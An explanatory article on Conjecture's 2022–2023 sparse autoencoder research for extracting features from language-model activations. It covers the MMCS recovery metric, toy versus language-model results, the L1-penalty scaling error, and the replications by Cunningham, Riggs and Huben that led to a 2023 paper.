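# Conjecture's April 2023 "Small Update" to Its Sparse Autoencoder Report

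## What the December 2022 report found on artificial data and on a language model

On 30 April 2023, Lee Sharkey of the AI safety company Conjecture posted *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*. The post linked to ten slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, in which Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge returned to a method for working out what a neural network's internal activity represents. Their December 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, had reported that the method worked on artificial data but gave puzzling results on a language model. The slides were written for readers who already knew both results.

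### Superposition

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers called activations. A list of n numbers is a vector in n-dimensional space, and much research on interpreting networks assumes that networks represent properties of the input as directions in that space, called features. One feature might stand for plural nouns, another for text in French. The activation vector is then the sum of the active features, each scaled by how strongly it is present.

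Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so a researcher cannot read a network neuron by neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered the explanation that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, a condition known as superposition. They trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild them. Given five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were usually active kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the features were sparse, so that most of them were inactive at any moment, the network stored extra ones in directions that were no longer at right angles. This causes interference, because activating one feature looks like a faint activation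 of its neighbours. However, sparse features are seldom active at the same time, and the network's nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise.

The usual tools for finding structure in data fail when features are in superposition. Principal component analysis, for instance, looks for perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and a space of n dimensions can have only n such directions. If three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane and only one is active at a time, the data lie on three rays that are easy to see on a plot. Principal component analysis returns two perpendicular axes, and at most one of the three rays can lie along an axis.

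Even if the directions are known, recovering the strength of each feature from an activation vector means solving n equations in more than n unknowns, which have either no solution or infinitely many. In the example of the plane, the three directions add up to zero, so a point on the first ray could be one unit of the first feature, two units of the first plus one each of the others, or any of infinitely many other combinations. The assumption of sparsity selects the first description because it is the only one that uses a single feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore described finding features in an already trained network as a fairly standard problem of sparse coding, the branch of statistics that writes data as combinations of a few elements from a large set. They also considered training networks without superposition, and combining the two approaches. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tried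 sparse coding in about the simplest form available.

### The sparse autoencoder

Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to reproduce the activations of the first. It takes in an activation vector x with h entries and passes it through one hidden layer of J units. The hidden layer computes

c = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result c is a list of J numbers, none of them negative, which the autoencoder treats as the strengths of J candidate features. A second matrix D then turns the strengths back into an activation vector, Dc. Each column of D is one learned direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. With J larger than h, the dictionary can hold more directions than the space has dimensions.

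Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following loss as small as possible:

(1/h) ‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) Σ |cⱼ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the coefficient α times the total activation in the hidden layer. The columns of D must have length one. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking c and scaling up D to compensate.

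An example with a single hidden unit shows how the two terms conflict. Suppose the unit has to reproduce the number 2, and the loss is the squared error plus λ times the unit's activation. The best activation is then 2 − λ/2, which is 1.5 when λ is 1 and falls to zero once λ reaches 4. So even a moderate penalty makes the autoencoder understate the strength of a feature, and a large enough penalty stops it from representing the feature at all.

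The loss doesn't measure whether the autoencoder finds the directions that really produced the data, so it might have reached a low loss with some other dictionary. The authors had thought this quite possible. Mathematicians had proved that minimising an L1 penalty can recover sparse combinations under suitable conditions, which gave some hope, but it took an experiment to find out whether a plain autoencoder trained by gradient descent would do so.

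### Measuring recovery

An experiment of this kind needs a score for how well a learned dictionary matches the true features. The order of the columns carries no information, so the score cannot compare the first column with the first feature, the second with the second, and so on. The authors used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. For G true features F₁ to F_G and a dictionary with columns D₁ to D_J,

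MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(F_g, D_j).

In words: for each true feature, find the closest column in the dictionary, and average those closest similarities over the true features.

Suppose there are two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary's columns are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The first feature has an exact match, with similarity 1, and the second is closest to (0.6, 0.8), with similarity 0.8. The MMCS is the mean of these, 0.9. The third column matches neither feature and doesn't affect the score. If the average instead runs over the three columns, each matched to its closest true feature, the similarities are 1, 0.8 and 0, and the mean is 0.6. The measure therefore depends on which set is the reference.

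The score also hides how well individual features match. A score of 0.9 could come from one perfect match and one fair one, or from two equally good ones, so readers of the report asked to see the whole distribution. The score doesn't detect redundant copies of the same feature either, a weakness the report acknowledged.

### Results on artificial data

The December 2022 report built its artificial (toy) data from 512 ground truth features, which were random directions in a 256-dimensional space. Each data point combined about five features on average, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. To imitate a real network more closely, the report made some features much more common than others and correlated the features' chances of appearing.

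With a dictionary of the right size, 512, the autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely for values of α between about 0.03 and 0.3. The report calls this range a "Goldilocks zone". Below it, too many hidden units were active at once, and the autoencoder could reproduce the data well even with the wrong directions in its dictionary, so low reconstruction error does not prove that the true features were recovered. Above it, too few units were active to describe the data.

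Recovery of the features stayed nearly complete for dictionaries between one and eight times the true size, declining slowly as the dictionaries grew. Larger dictionaries needed a larger α, partly because the penalty is divided by J, so anyone applying the method would have to search over both settings together. In a side experiment, autoencoders that learned to remove added noise also recovered the features, though usually slightly less accurately and only within a narrower range of settings.

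In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data by the same procedure and again found a zone of near-perfect recovery, provided the autoencoder had enough hidden units to represent all the features.

It is unclear how much this success implies for real networks, because the toy data made the task easy. Two random directions in 256 dimensions are typically within a few degrees of perpendicular, and only about five features were active at a time, so they interfered little with one another. Commenters on the report thought two features per dimension was far too few. Another commenter asked why all the features should have the same scale, since nothing guarantees this in a trained network, and the authors agreed that they had no principled reason for it.

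### Three signs for use without ground truth

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the MMCS against them can't be computed. The December 2022 report instead proposed three quantities that could be measured without the true features and that indicated the right settings on the toy data. The hope was that if real data made one of them misleading, the others would reveal the error.

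One sign was the number of dead neurons, hidden units that never activate. When a dictionary has fewer units than there are features, every unit has something useful to represent. When it has more, the penalty can push the surplus units to zero, where they receive no training signal and so stay. On the toy data, dead neurons almost never appeared in dictionaries of the true size or smaller. The largest dictionary with no dead neurons had exactly 512 units, and the largest penalty that still produced none was an α of 0.177. This combination was well inside the zone of good recovery. On this reasoning, one can find the number of features by enlarging the dictionary until dead neurons begin to appear.

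The report called the next sign loss stickiness. As α increased on the toy data, the reconstruction error stayed roughly level over a wide range and then jumped. The L1 term had a similar flat stretch before it dropped to zero. Where the two flat stretches overlapped, recovery was good. This makes sense if the dictionary has found the true features, because the description of each data point is then already about as sparse as it can be, and a somewhat higher penalty changes little. A dictionary that is too small has no such plateau, since any gain in sparsity reduces accuracy. To show both terms in one plot, the report added their standardised logarithms. The combined plot was hard to read, particularly for dictionary size, and the researchers agreed in reply to a commenter that looking at the two terms separately was probably better.

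The last sign, MMCS-with-larger, compares a learned dictionary with a larger one trained separately, finding the closest match in the larger dictionary for each column of the smaller. Two autoencoders that both find the true features will agree, while two that miss them will probably disagree, because there are many ways to be wrong. According to the report, a dictionary that is too small would learn the most common features or blends of features that tend to occur together, while one that is too large would learn all the true features plus some dead units or duplicates. Agreement should then peak when the smaller dictionary has the right size, and the report describes such a peak.

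Robert Huben, who wrote a mathematical explanation of the report, disagreed with this reading of the plot. The highest value appeared to belong to a dictionary of half the right size, at an α of about 0.18. Huben conjectured that small dictionaries learn true features, starting with the most frequent, rather than blends. If a dictionary with 256 hidden units learned the 256 most common features exactly, and a larger one learned all 512, every column of the smaller dictionary would have a perfect match. MMCS-with-larger would then be 1, even though the smaller dictionary lacked half of the features, because the average covers only the features it has learned.

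The objection is serious for anyone who wants to count features this way, since a dictionary that is much too small can still score highly. It matters less if the measure is used as a warning, because two dictionaries that differ in most of their directions cannot both have found the true ones.

### Results on the language model

The real data came from a language model that the researchers had trained on Wikipedia text. It was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with six layers and about 31 million parameters. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared vector, the residual stream, which had 256 dimensions in this model. Each layer also contains a feedforward block, or MLP, which had 1,024 hidden neurons here. The autoencoders learned to reproduce the activations of these neurons. For one layer, the researchers stored about 15 million residual stream vectors, which took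 up about 8 gigabytes.

Sharkey and colleagues presented the second layer as roughly representative of the others. They later summed up the comparison as showing "substantial differences between toy data and language model data", and all three signs contributed to that conclusion.

No dead neurons appeared, even in the largest dictionaries, which had 102,400 hidden units. Taken at face value, this meant that the dictionaries were still too small and that the layer used more than 102,400 features. But the test for dead neurons was lenient. A unit counted as dead only if it had stayed at zero for the last 3,000 batches of 256 vectors, so a single activation in 768,000 vectors was enough for it not to count. Noise in the data could produce that activation, and the report listed irreducible noise as a possible cause.

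The loss plot again showed a diagonal boundary beyond which the penalty was too strong, but it had no clear peak to mark the right dictionary size. The loss fell sharply at around 1,024 hidden units and was fairly flat at around 32,000. The drop at 1,024 may be weak evidence about features, because the MLP also has 1,024 neurons, so that is the smallest dictionary with enough directions to span the whole space.

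The toy data and the language model differed most clearly on MMCS-with-larger. On the toy data, dictionaries of suitable size had agreed closely. On the language model, the score never rose above about 0.4, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees. This is better than chance, since random directions in 1,024 dimensions would reach only about 0.14 even with 100,000 candidates to choose from, but it is far below what two autoencoders would score if they had found the same features. A faint "finger" of higher agreement ran across the plot, as it had on the toy data, but it was unclear whether it ended within the range of sizes tried.

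The report took the absence of dead neurons as "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model had more than 100,000 features in superposition. That would be over 400 for each dimension of the residual stream, or 100 for each MLP neuron. Geometry does not rule this out, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The researchers also did not find the number absurd for a model with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens (words and word fragments). They warned readers to treat the estimate with great caution, and Sharkey later regretted having published it. It still affected their plans. If large models had features in the same proportion, extracting them might cost more than training the models had, so building networks without superposition began to look more attractive.

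The low agreement between dictionaries is a reason to distrust the 100,000 figure. The argument from dead neurons assumes that the hidden units have converged on features and that every unit is alive because it has a feature to represent. Dictionaries that share so few directions give little evidence that their units have converged.

The report gave several possible explanations for the mismatch. The dictionaries might have been too small for a layer with an enormous number of features. The activations might be much noisier than the toy data, in which case averaging the most similar features from several dictionaries could help. MLP activations might also have some property that the toy data lacked, and the report suggested testing this on a transformer trained on a simple algorithmic task, which would have fewer features to find. In the discussion under the report, its authors also accepted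 that features in a real network probably interfere with one another more strongly than those in the toy data did.

The authors also listed undertraining, noting that the loss had nearly levelled off but the feature directions might still be changing, and that longer training was a possible remedy. Many different dictionaries reproduce the data about equally well, so an autoencoder may reach a fairly low loss long before it finds the right dictionary. The risk is greatest for large dictionaries, which take longer to converge. The largest one here had about 210 million weights, nearly seven times the number of parameters in the language model, and fewer than 150 stored vectors for each hidden unit. When a commenter asked about training, the authors replied that undertrained autoencoders worried them too and that they would want to look into it in the next phase. They told another commenter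 that they strongly suspected some of the trouble came from having too little language model data.

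## What the April 2023 update changed and what it found

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did most of the follow-up work in January and February 2023, within weeks of the first report. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, which Sharkey posted at the end of April, describes the work as "very small and scrappy" because the team had found little time for it. They used the same procedure as before but replaced both the toy data and the language model.

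### Changes to the experiment

| | December 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| True features in the toy data | 512 | 512 |
| Dimensions of the toy data | 256 | 64 |
| True features per dimension | 2 | 8 |
| Decline in frequency from common to rare features | exponential | power law |
| Residual stream of the language model | 256 | 16 |
| MLP activations per layer | 1,024 | 64 |
| Layer studied | second | third |
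| Loss stickiness | shown | dropped |

The update kept the 512 true features but reduced the number of dimensions from 256 to 64. A typical feature's closest neighbour among 511 other random directions has a cosine similarity to it of about 0.19 in 256 dimensions and about 0.37 in 64, so neighbouring features interfere roughly twice as much. The toy data also now had as many dimensions as the MLP activations, which makes the two sets of plots easier to compare.

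This responded to the readers who had thought two features per dimension were too few. Sharkey and colleagues planned to try more than eight when they had time.

The switch to a power law changed how rare the rarest features were. Under a power law in which a feature's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the 512th most common feature is half as common as the 256th. Under an exponential decline in which each feature is 1 per cent rarer than the one before it, the 512th is only about a thirteenth as common as the 256th. A power law therefore tends to leave a long tail of features that are rare but still turn up. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow a power law, which makes it a reasonable guess for features, though the authors listed the real distribution as an open question.

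The update dropped loss stickiness because readers had found the plot combining its two losses hard to interpret. When a commenter asked why the slides marked the measure as "deprecated", Sharkey answered that there was no theoretical reason, but that the losses had been combined poorly and separate plots would have taken up space without adding much. The measure had also been the worst of the three at distinguishing full from partial recovery of the features. Sharkey expected later work to use the losses again in some way.

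Other criticisms from December remained unaddressed. The update's list of changes does not include features of different typical strengths or plots of the full distribution of similarity scores.

The language model changed the most. It still had six layers, but its residual stream was only 16 numbers wide, which is tiny even for a research model. As a result, the autoencoders took much less compute to train. One with 1,024 hidden units and 64 inputs has about 131,000 weights, compared with about 210 million in the largest autoencoder from December. But a model this narrow can't represent language in much detail, so success on it is only modest evidence that the method would work on a useful model.

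### What the plots showed

The post's main finding was that the plots for the toy data and the language model were now "much more similar". The comparison used dead neurons and MMCS-with-larger, and the post does not quantify the similarity.

The authors concluded "very, very tentatively" that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features. As in the December report, the estimate assumes that if the language model's plots change at about the same dictionary size as the toy plots, the layer has about as many features as the toy data.

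However, the lower end of the estimate, 512, is also the number of features the researchers chose for the toy data. This may be a coincidence, or the shape of the plots may have depended mostly on what the two experiments had in common, such as the 64 dimensions. The slides report only one toy dataset. Others with, say, 256 and 2,048 features in 64 dimensions would help to settle the matter. The estimate would be much stronger if the pattern moved with the number of true features and only the datasets with 512 to 1,024 features matched the language model. Huben's objection applies here too, because a dictionary that is too small can still agree closely with larger ones.

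The December and April language model plots are also hard to compare directly because high similarity is easier to reach by chance in fewer dimensions. Among 1,000 random directions in 64 dimensions, the one closest to any given direction has a similarity of about 0.39. That is almost as high as the December dictionaries' best score, which was far above chance in their 1,024 dimensions. Part of any rise in agreement between dictionaries would therefore have come from shrinking the model. April's comparison between the toy data and the language model doesn't have this problem, because both had 64 dimensions.

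### The sampled features

The slides also describe what individual features respond to, which the December report had not done for its language model. For each feature, the researchers collected the text passages that activated it most strongly and looked for what they had in common. For feature 324, these passages had a comma after a number.

Sharkey and colleagues list their interpretations of a random sample of 31 features. Many are narrow and easy to state. One feature responded to Greek letters, another to the 9 in years of the form 19xx, and another to the "'t" in contractions such as "don't". A fourth responded to hyphens between words in a list, and a fifth to patients or individuals in a medical context.

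Four of the 31 features responded to a dot, each in a different setting:

- the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr"
- the full stop in "U.S."
- the full stop after "blogger" in a web address
- the decimal point in numbers that appear in inequalities

These features are more informative than a feature for Greek letters. The dictionary separated the four cases by context, which a feature that only identified the current character would not do, since the character is the same each time. Similarly, the word "score" activated one feature when it meant upvotes on a website and another when it had a scientific or musical sense.

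The authors marked six features as polysemantic or possibly polysemantic. One of these responded to "Eqs", an abbreviation for equations, and also to "medull-" and "mening-", fragments of words about the brain. They thought a seventh feature might be dead. Five others have descriptions that sound polysemantic, though the authors did not mark them that way. For example, one covers "parking" and the token "Im", another covers August, March and "section", and a third covers "Today", "Now" and "Yes". Excluding these twelve leaves 19 of the 31 features with a single recognisable meaning, and some of their labels are guesses, such as "(Kind of) scientific nouns?".

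The authors estimated from labels like these that roughly 600 features were easy to label. The post doesn't give the calculation, but two simple ones come close. The stricter count, 19 out of 31, gives about 610 in a dictionary of 1,000 features, a size consistent with the feature numbers in the sample, which run up to 984. The authors' own markings leave 24 out of 31, which gives about 595 if the layer has 768 features, the midpoint of their range. Both figures are rough because the sample has only 31 features. On the stricter count, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 76 per cent.

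Looking only at the strongest examples probably makes the features seem easier to interpret than they are. A feature can respond to one thing when it is strongly active and to something else when it is weakly active, and the top examples would show only the first. The researchers also wrote the labels themselves, knowing that their method had found the features.

The December model was trained on text from Wikipedia, but the upvotes, forum text and blog addresses in the sample are not typical of Wikipedia. At least some of the text in the new experiment therefore probably came from a broader collection, though this is not in the list of changes.

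### Was undertraining the cause?

Sharkey and colleagues suspected that the December plots looked different because of "severely undertrained sparse autoencoders". Sharkey repeated this view in a later review of the first report, calling its language model results underwhelming.

Undertraining is a plausible explanation. Hidden units that have not settled will point in different directions in each dictionary, which would account for the low agreement. The L1 penalty also needs time to push surplus units to zero, so undertraining could explain why no neurons had died, even in dictionaries with 102,400 units. A smaller dictionary would also be easier to train. The data that provided fewer than 150 vectors for each unit of the largest December dictionary would provide more than 14,000 for each unit of a dictionary with 1,024.

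The update did not test undertraining separately. The researchers changed the language model, the layer and the toy data in the same round, and the slides show no rerun of the December model with longer training. The list of changes doesn't mention training length either. The team did plan to get "even more consistent features" by training on "even more data", which suggests that they had already increased the data and that the dictionaries still did not fully agree.

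The results fit at least two other explanations about as well as they fit undertraining. First, the December dictionaries may have been too small. If the old model had more features than the largest dictionary could hold, its plots would have looked wrong however long the training lasted. A model with a residual stream of 16 numbers might have only several hundred features, well within the range of sizes tried, in which case its plots would look normal. Second, the old toy data may have been too easy. The authors had accepted in December that this was probably a large part of the problem, and they then made the toy data harder in the same round of work that led them to blame undertraining.

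The direct test for undertraining would have been to train the December dictionaries for longer, on more activations from the same model, and see whether their agreement rose above 0.4. Stopping training early on the new toy data would have been another test, and would have taken less compute. If undertraining was the cause, this should have reproduced the December pattern of low agreement and no dead neurons, even though the toy data was known to contain the true features. The researchers who replicated the work soon afterwards examined the effect of longer training on their own small model.

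### The figure of 100,000 features

If undertraining explains the absence of dead neurons, the earlier estimate of more than 100,000 features loses its main support. The new count is much weaker evidence against the estimate, because it comes from a different model and there is no reason to expect the number of features per dimension to be constant. The old estimate came to about 400 features per dimension of the residual stream, while the new one, 512 to 1,024 features in 16 dimensions, comes to 32 to 64. If the number per dimension were constant, the old model would have had about 8,000 to 16,000 features. If the number of features instead grew with the square of the dimension, the old model would have had between 131,000 and 262,000, which is consistent with the original figure. The authors still wanted to find out how the number of features relates to the number of dimensions, as part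 of judging whether the method would be feasible for future models.

In a later review, Sharkey explained the regret over publishing a specific number. Sharkey said that many people seemed to have read too much into it despite all the qualifications, and that leaving out either the number or the language model results could have prevented this. Pierre Peigné, whom Sharkey supervised in the AI safety training programme SERI MATS, was among those who took the figure seriously. In the discussion of *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, Peigné quoted the estimate as a reason to worry about computing costs, but noted that it needed more evidence and wondered whether there had been an update.

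### Peigné's faster initialisation

The slides list better initialisation as a step Peigné had already completed. The original experiments had set the autoencoder's starting weights to perpendicular directions unrelated to the data. Peigné used data points instead. Each data point is a mixture of a few true features, so it already points partly towards them. For example, an equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each.

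Peigné tested this on toy data with 256, 512 or 1,024 features in 128 dimensions. The MMCS with the true features began at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.30 for the original method. Starting from raw data reached a score of 0.95 sooner in two of the three settings, but the original method was always faster at reaching higher scores. Peigné attributed this to rare features, which the final gains depend on and which are either missing from a random sample of data points or obscured by common features.

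To deal with this, Peigné tried to find rare features to include in the starting values. One approach grouped similar data points and subtracted a group's average from one of its members, hoping to leave a rare feature. Another looked for outliers. The best variant reached 0.99 about 10 per cent sooner than the original method. But the results were erratic. Outlier detection beat the original method when rare features made up 10 or 20 per cent of the starting values, but not 15 per cent. Peigné described the findings as "a bit weird and not very conclusive".

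This gain is small, and it was never tested on a real language model in that project. It also does little for undertraining, where the difficulty is in the late stages. Later autoencoder software uses the same basic idea, which OSU NLP Group's *Datapoint Initialization*, a page of the software's documentation, credits independently to Peigné and Anthropic. That version subtracts the average of the data from each chosen point and blends the result with random numbers.

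The order in which features appear also matters for large models. A commenter on the April post suggested that a partial dictionary might be enough if the most important features came first. Sharkey strongly suspected that the most common features came first, but common features are not necessarily important. The autoencoder's loss measures how well it reproduces the activations, not how much each feature affects the language model's predictions.

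### What the authors left for later

Sharkey and colleagues planned to show that their features were more monosemantic than individual neurons or random directions, but the slides don't include that comparison. This is the most important omission, because without the comparison the estimate of 600 readable features is hard to interpret. People are good at finding patterns in a handful of examples, and some neurons in the same layer may have had equally clear themes. A fair test would have mixed features, neurons and random directions and asked people to label them without knowing which was which.

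The authors also wanted evidence that the language model used the features. A feature that is active on the full stop after "Mr" might have no effect on the model's prediction of the next word. They proposed silencing, activating or swapping features to see how the model's behaviour changed, and selecting features with a technique from ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in language models. They also hoped to connect features to the model's weights and so trace its circuits, the chains of computation that lead from one feature to another.

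The Conjecture team also wanted to repeat the experiment on larger language models, combine similar features from different autoencoders, and automate the labelling. They hoped to replace their exhaustive grid of settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next setting to try.

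## The 2023 replications and the paper that grew out of them

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so anyone who wanted to check the results had to rebuild the experiments. On 2 June 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs published *[Replication] Conjecture’s Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, which reproduced the results on artificial data and came with public code. Sharkey answered questions and Peigné supplied some of the code that generated the data, so the replication was not fully independent. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic and Adam Shai had also carried out replications. Two weeks later, Cunningham and Riggs reported that they had replicated the April slides on a language model of their own.

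### A second small language model

Their transformer had six layers, like Conjecture's, but was twice as wide, with 32 numbers in the residual stream and 128 MLP activations per layer. They trained it for about nine hours on four graphics cards, using Andrej Karpathy's open-source program nanoGPT. It was still a very weak language model. Its loss on web text was 5.13, a perplexity of about 170, which means its predictions were on average about as uncertain as a choice among 170 equally likely tokens.

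The autoencoders were trained on the second layer's MLP activations. Small dictionaries agreed closely with larger ones, and the passages that activated a feature most strongly often had a clear theme, such as letters standing for variables in equations. Cunningham and Riggs said they had reproduced all the core results, though they too had not yet systematically compared the features with individual neurons.

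However, agreement fell as the dictionaries grew. The scores of individual features suggested that this was not because the larger dictionaries had stopped finding consistent features.

### Two groups of features

Cunningham and Riggs plotted the individual similarities that MMCS-with-larger averages and found two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3. Robert Huben examined the pattern in *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, using six autoencoders with 256 to 8,192 hidden units, each trained from a different random start.

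The lower peak is where unrelated directions would fall. If F(x) is the probability that one random direction has a similarity of at most x to a given feature, then the probability that the closest of M random directions does is F(x)^M. With 8,192 candidates in 128 dimensions, the closest match typically has a similarity of about 0.33. Huben also generated random dictionaries and compared their scores with the learned dictionary's scores below 0.5. The histograms were nearly identical. The learned one differed from the random ones by less than twice as much as the random ones differed from each other.

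A feature's group also hardly depended on which larger dictionary Huben used for the comparison. Features from the 1,024-unit dictionary that had a near-perfect match in the 2,048-unit dictionary usually had one in the 4,096-unit dictionary too, and those without a match in one usually had none in the other. The matches are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a particular training run.

The average doesn't show this, and it can fall even when the autoencoders find more features. In Huben's smallest dictionary, only 7 of the 256 features scored below 0.5. In the dictionary with 4,096 units, less than a quarter of the features had a close match, but that was still more features than in the smallest dictionary. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,096 matched, and that matched features score 1 and the rest 0.3. The average would then drop from 0.98 to 0.47 while the number of matched features quadrupled.

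The same reasoning applies to the December language model, where average agreement never rose above about 0.4. That average could come from a dictionary in which 30 per cent of the features had perfect matches and the rest matched at the chance level of about 0.14. The December autoencoders may therefore have found a core of consistent features that the plots did not show. Only the distribution of scores, which readers had requested at the time, could have settled this.

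Huben wrote that the unmatched features could be dead neurons, the result of fitting noise, or meaningful features that the larger dictionary had missed. Huben had no evidence to favour one explanation over the others, but Cunningham and Riggs had noted that many features in their 2,048-unit dictionary were never active, so dead neurons probably accounted for some of the unmatched features. The number of matched features was still rising at 4,096 units, so the replication gave no clear upper limit on the number of features, whereas the update had estimated 512 to 1,024.

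### The effect of longer training

Cunningham and Riggs also checked whether undertraining, the update's explanation for the December mismatch, could account for the remaining disagreement between their own dictionaries. MMCS-with-larger rose with further training, but so slowly that they could not tell whether the dictionaries would ever fully agree, and they called the evidence mixed.

The average score rose slowly partly because an average is not very sensitive to large changes in a small share of features. The number of features scoring above 0.9 grew significantly, but if 100 features in a dictionary of 2,048 went from 0.3 to 0.95, the average would rise by only about 0.03.

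Longer training helped, but it may not have been enough, since more of the same training will not revive dead neurons. Cunningham and Riggs suggested freezing the features that had converged and strongly perturbing the others, and hoped for a larger budget to train on many more examples. Their test also used a new model, so its results can't be used to determine how much of the original mismatch came from undertraining.

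### Features spread across neurons

Another result went against expectations. If a feature involves only a few neurons, the network's nonlinear step can more easily filter out interference from other features, and some models of superposition predict this arrangement. Cunningham measured how many neurons each feature effectively involved with the Simpson diversity index. For a feature with entries vᵢ, one form of this measure is

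(Σ |vᵢ|)² / Σ vᵢ².

This measure equals 1 if the feature lies on a single neuron and 128 if it weights all 128 equally. A random direction scores about 128 × 2/π, or 81.5, close to the average of 82 that Cunningham reported for random vectors. Features with close matches in larger dictionaries averaged 85, and those without averaged 83. Apart from two outliers, the learned features were therefore no more concentrated than random directions, and nobody could have found them by examining neurons one at a time.

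### The L1 penalty and dictionary size

The replication also exposed a mistake that the update had carried over from December. The loss divided the L1 penalty by the dictionary size J, so doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each unit.

Suppose a data point contains five features with an average strength of 0.5, for a total activation of 2.5. Adding hidden units that stay at zero changes neither this total nor the reconstruction. But with α fixed at 0.1, the penalty shrinks:

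| Dictionary size J | Cost per unit of activation (α/J) | Penalty on a total of 2.5 | α needed for the same pressure as at J = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.000195 | 0.00049 | 0.1 |
| 1,024 | 0.000098 | 0.00024 | 0.2 |
| 4,096 | 0.000024 | 0.00006 | 0.8 |

Settings with the same ratio of α to J behave alike. They lie along a diagonal when α and J are plotted on logarithmic axes, which explains the diagonal lines in Conjecture's plots. When Cunningham and Riggs removed the division, the lines became vertical, and one value of α worked for a wide range of dictionary sizes. All six autoencoders that Huben analysed used an α of 0.001.

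Charlie Steiner had come close to the answer in December 2022, in the comments on Conjecture's first report. Steiner saw no reason why useless extra dictionary entries should change the point at which the penalty became too strong, and asked whether the loss was being scaled by the number of dimensions somewhere. Sharkey confirmed that the penalty used the mean activation and added the missing terms to the report's formula. Sharkey argued that averaging kept the penalty from changing wildly relative to the reconstruction error when the dictionary grew.

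Total activation in a sparse dictionary stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows, because the number of features in the data does not change, so this is not a good reason for the division. Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly" and said it had made good settings harder to find.

The mistake does not invalidate the earlier experiments, which searched over many combinations of α and J, but it complicates comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. The toy replication calculated MMCS-with-larger for dictionaries with the same α, so the larger dictionary in each pair had a weaker penalty, which could have reduced the agreement between the two. The mistake may also have contributed to the lack of dead neurons in December. A dictionary with 102,400 units needs an α 200 times as large as one with 512 to penalize each unit equally, and a search that did not go that high would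 have left surplus units alive.

### Riggs's features in Pythia-70M

On 5 July 2023, Riggs applied the method to Pythia-70M, a model that the open research group EleutherAI had trained for general research. It has 70 million parameters and 2,048 MLP activations per layer. In *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs reported more than 600 features in one layer and expected that 8,000 to 16,000 were learnable. The update's estimate of 600 readable features was for a different model, so the similarity is a coincidence.

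Riggs examined one feature much more closely than the April slides had examined any. It was active on the dollar sign that opens a mathematical expression in the typesetting language LaTeX. Riggs looked at examples across its full range of activation, not just the strongest, and nearly all were LaTeX. The feature also activated weakly on a sum of money, "$ 100 billion". Adding the word "sold" before the dollar sign sharply reduced the activation, as expected if the feature distinguishes mathematics from money. Removing the feature from the model's activations changed the model's predictions only for LaTeX-related tokens.

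To avoid relying on an unusually good case, Riggs spent about two minutes on each of the 70 features with the closest matches in a second dictionary, and also checked features with poor matches. The poorly matched features tended to be more polysemantic, and most were dead or nearly dead, with fewer than ten activations in 500,000 tokens. However, after training other dictionaries on more data, Riggs found more unmatched features that looked meaningful, so at least some of the disagreement arose because one dictionary contained features that another lacked.

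### Automated scores

Because judging features by hand is slow and prone to wishful thinking, Cunningham used an automated method from OpenAI in *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, published on 17 July. GPT-4 receives five text fragments that strongly activate a feature and writes an explanation of what they have in common. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

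In an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the learned features scored higher than neurons, random directions, and directions from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). In the residual stream, they scored no higher than the individual coordinates. Cunningham traced this to scoring two kinds of fragment together. Some coordinates stay high throughout a passage full of numbers, so the explanation "numeric values" separates that passage from random text without predicting any of the variation within it. When Cunningham scored the two kinds separately, the learned features beat every alternative on both.

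Evidence from a measure adopted after a disappointing result is weak on its own. The team's next paper strengthened the case by also reporting an advantage on the combined score.

### The September 2023 paper

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues brought this work together under Sharkey's supervision in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The machine learning conference ICLR published the paper the following year as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

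The paper mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Its autoencoders used the same directions to detect features and to rebuild the activations, which halved the memory they needed. Their loss was the squared error plus α times the total activation, without the division by dictionary size. Each autoencoder was trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, which took less than an hour on one graphics card.

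The team moved away from MLP activations partly because it had trouble training dictionaries on them. In the middle and later MLP layers, so many units died that there could be fewer live units than neurons. In a dictionary with twice as many units as neurons, less than half might be active enough to score. The update had estimated 8 to 16 features per MLP dimension in its tiny model, but in the paper's larger model the team could not reliably learn more than one per dimension. Huben noted in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that the team had not restarted dead units during training.

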